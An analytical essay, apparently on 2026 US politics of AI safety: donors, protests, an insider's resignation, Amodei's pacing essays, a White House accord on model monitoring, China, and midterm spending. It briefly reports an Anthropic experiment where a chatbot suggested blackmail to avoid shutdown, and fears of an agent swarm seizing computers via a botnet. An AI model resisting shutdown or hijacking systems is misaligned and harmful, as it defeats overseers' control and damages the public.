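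In 2022 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. At the state level, Encode, which began as a student group, was an official sponsor of California's SB 1047.

The protest groups have much less money and disagree about tactics. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days, living on vitamins and electrolytes, but the company did not respond. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Reichstadter helped found Stop AI with a man he had met through PauseAI, which doesn't allow direct action. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If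 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Such an attack is a reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence for or against the book's argument.

### From warning to campaign

Online creators have an incentive to make warnings more dramatic. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested using blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The Post doesn't suggest that the detail was false, but viewers got a different impression of the research from the one Anthropic had emphasised.

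Sponsors don't always ask creators to warn about extinction. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society, and videos about jobs counted. Hank Green, who made a sponsored video with ControlAI for his science channel, leans towards the view that it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

Coxon apparently got professional help quickly. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, relays a Pirate Wires report that the public-relations firm DEY. was trying to book an interview for him on 9 September, the day after his thread. The firm represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI. That day Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered "Not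 at all". He told The Washington Post that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to amplify it.

If Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Fox was misleading at best. His statement to the Post could still be true, because the email was sent the day after the thread. But Pirate Wires also says the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement, which would mean someone there knew about it beforehand. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to the outlet. There is no documentation of how far campaign groups coach insiders on what to say, in his case or in general.

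### Why politicians like the argument

In his victory speech on election night in November 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told supporters, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction" (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). His argument rests entirely on what the people building AI say, so he didn't have to explain how AI would kill anyone or even say he believed it would.

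Insider warnings persuade people partly because they sound like admissions against interest. Courts give extra weight to statements that could harm the person making them, since people rarely say such things unless they believe them. Similarly, a car maker that calls its own brakes dangerous is more convincing than a rival that says the same.

It also lets politicians avoid making the technical case. Ladish told the creators in Berkeley that ordinary people don't talk about "recursive self-improvement" or "mesa-optimizers" (AI systems that develop goals of their own during training). And it suits both parties, because left-wing politicians can use it against billionaires and right-wing politicians can use it against Silicon Valley's elite, without the two sides having to agree on a remedy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the alarm was already bipartisan by the afternoon after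 Coxon's thread.

The argument is weaker when it comes from a chief executive whose company might gain from strict rules, and much of the opposition to the campaign focuses on this weakness.

Campaigners disagree about how much to talk about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked it lowest among possible concerns about AI. Some campaigners therefore prefer to start with jobs or the water that data centres use. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this approach "too clever by half", arguing that it isn't honest and that people notice when someone is playing games. The criticism about honesty may be right, but no published trial seems to have compared the two approaches.

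### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, the Future of Life Institute held its "Pro-Human Assembly" for nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. Axios had reported the day before that Coxon would take part. Guests included actors, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. In March, ahead of the assembly, the institute had issued 33 principles, including keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable.

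WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders argued society shouldn't let developers keep improving their products if company leaders admit they are losing control of them. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke next. "We're not doomers," he said, but he wasn't going to give the companies "carte blanche."

Their remedies were nearly opposite. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology and remove Chinese nationals from American labs, which would make it harder to get the Chinese cooperation a treaty needs. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, notes that most speakers wanted stronger safeguards but didn't necessarily agree on which ones. The Assembly showed that fear of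 AI companies crosses party lines, which helps draw attention to the subject but doesn't produce votes for any particular bill.

### Amodei's essay

In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory government testing of advanced models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

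His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to do this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

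Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a serious reason for a slowdown, but it assumes that researchers would make enough progress on alignment in that time, which nobody can promise.

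Musk replied "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis also supported the essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also promised to let in independent evaluators. However, supporting the essay did not commit anyone to a particular speed. *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, observed that no lab had fully backed any of the big state or federal proposals, apart from Anthropic's support for California's law.

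In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends on choices that builders and societies make. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and calls that example "woefully inadequate".

### The White House accord

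On 29 September Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The accord is much weaker than the essay and lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

| Amodei's essay | White House accord |
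|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access | An outside auditor, with no rule on who chooses it |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Coordination with other governments, including China's | No such commitment |

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say what standards the auditors will apply. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, every signatory already had all four layers in some form. The accord says that it may later "make sense" to turn the steps into law. Amodei said at the White House, "The mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

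### The race with China

Trump called proponents of a slowdown "treasonists". His main argument is that China will take the lead if America hesitates, which would put America in "a very bad position". House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument against a moratorium.

Amodei replies that America can slow down and stay ahead if it keeps advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protects its models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sanger and Volz report that Trump told reporters the United States was ahead of China "by a pretty good period", which helps Amodei's case because a country with a long lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. The third step of Amodei's plan, an agreement on pace, is the weak point because China is unlikely to welcome it from someone who also wants to restrict its chips.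 Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times dismissing Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### Why would companies ask for regulation?

Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suggested that the safety campaign might be a "Trojan horse" for protecting incumbents. The newsletter Dossier argues at length that Amodei and Altman want regulation to create a cartel, since smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply and would have to leave the market. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also described the labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

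An innocent answer to Vance's question is that a company may want to slow down but fear that its rivals won't, and so ask for a rule that binds them all. A company that wanted to shut rivals out would make the same request, so the request alone doesn't show the motive. The details of a law are more informative. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it poorly suited to shutting out start-ups.

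The word "cartel" fits one part of Amodei's plan. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products are restricting competition, whatever their reasons, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The public would also have to trust whoever supervised the agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't decide its pace. Karpf's argument supports public regulation, while Dossier's mostly opposes it.

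Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised "alarmism without solutions". When an interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The first remark is unfair to Amodei, who had published a plan three weeks earlier. The second is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic committed on its own to evaluators but not to a slower pace. Its defence is the familiar argument that less careful rivals would take the lead if it slowed down. Companies that wanted to slow down together would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, which only the government can give.

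### A funded movement

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology and called Coxon's warning a coordinated media operation. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a related charge about the groups' donors. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune finances Coefficient Giving, are among the movement's most important donors, and both did invest early in Anthropic.

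But an investor who only wanted to raise Anthropic's share value would be unlikely to fund a campaign to stop anyone, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence. The links are more worrying for milder proposals that Anthropic could accept. Daniel Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but he sees "a real risk" that many are too close to AI companies and reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them.

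The opponents also have interests at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears "made up", and his company sells chips that buyers would need less urgently if AI development slowed. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, although the two companies have often wanted different rules.

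### Objections from the left

Critics on the left share the suspicion of the companies' motives but usually want more regulation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, and ask why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. The FTC was already using them, and on 30 September it disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over incidents with their agents. Existing law may not cover everything, though, given Paul Ohm's warning about hacking offences.

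Others repeat Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, adds that the money going to both camps has polarised the field. As a result, she says, politicians either embrace "AI safety" or reject it, and the effects on civil rights get too little attention.

### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the midterms. Leading the Future, whose main donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Amodei. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it isn't spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. NDTV Profit gives these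 totals, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The success rates, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Many of those candidates also had little record on AI.

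The most expensive contest was the June primary for a congressional seat in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

Three Republicans backed by the industry group Leading the Future lost in the general election. The group and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, but she lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The other two ran in Montana and North Carolina. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety laws, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's, both won with Public First's help. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, who helped outline the SAFE AI Act two weeks after the election.

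Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But a candidate's party probably mattered much more than the source of the money. Democrats won control of Congress in a national wave, and Republicans on both sides of the AI argument lost. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that a committee linked to Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

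White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that cryptocurrency and AI committees lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Most of the committees' money in those races probably came from the cryptocurrency industry, since Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

### Did the warnings win votes?

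Nobody seems to have counted how many election advertisements mentioned extinction or quoted an insider. Reports on the winning campaigns mostly describe other themes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres, and Miller and colleagues describe Democrats in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on the same issue. Ossoff's line is good evidence that a politician found the builders' warnings useful, but he said it after he had won.

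The warnings also came too late to affect the biggest primaries the two networks funded, which took place in June, months before Coxon resigned. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries in total.

The exit polls don't settle the question either. In NBC's, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports another result, in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That question doesn't separate electricity bills from extinction risk, so it can't show how many people voted because of either. To find out, researchers would have to sort the advertisements by theme and test them on randomly chosen voters. Campaigns run such tests but rarely publish the results.

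Insiders had a clearer effect on campaign funding. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after many OpenAI employees objected to the group's part in Bores's defeat. The employees could influence him without a public warning because he had to work with them.

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded to the results by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. It also needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Carson predicts that every Democratic candidate for president in 2028 will support "a pause of some kind", but the winner won't take office until January 2029.
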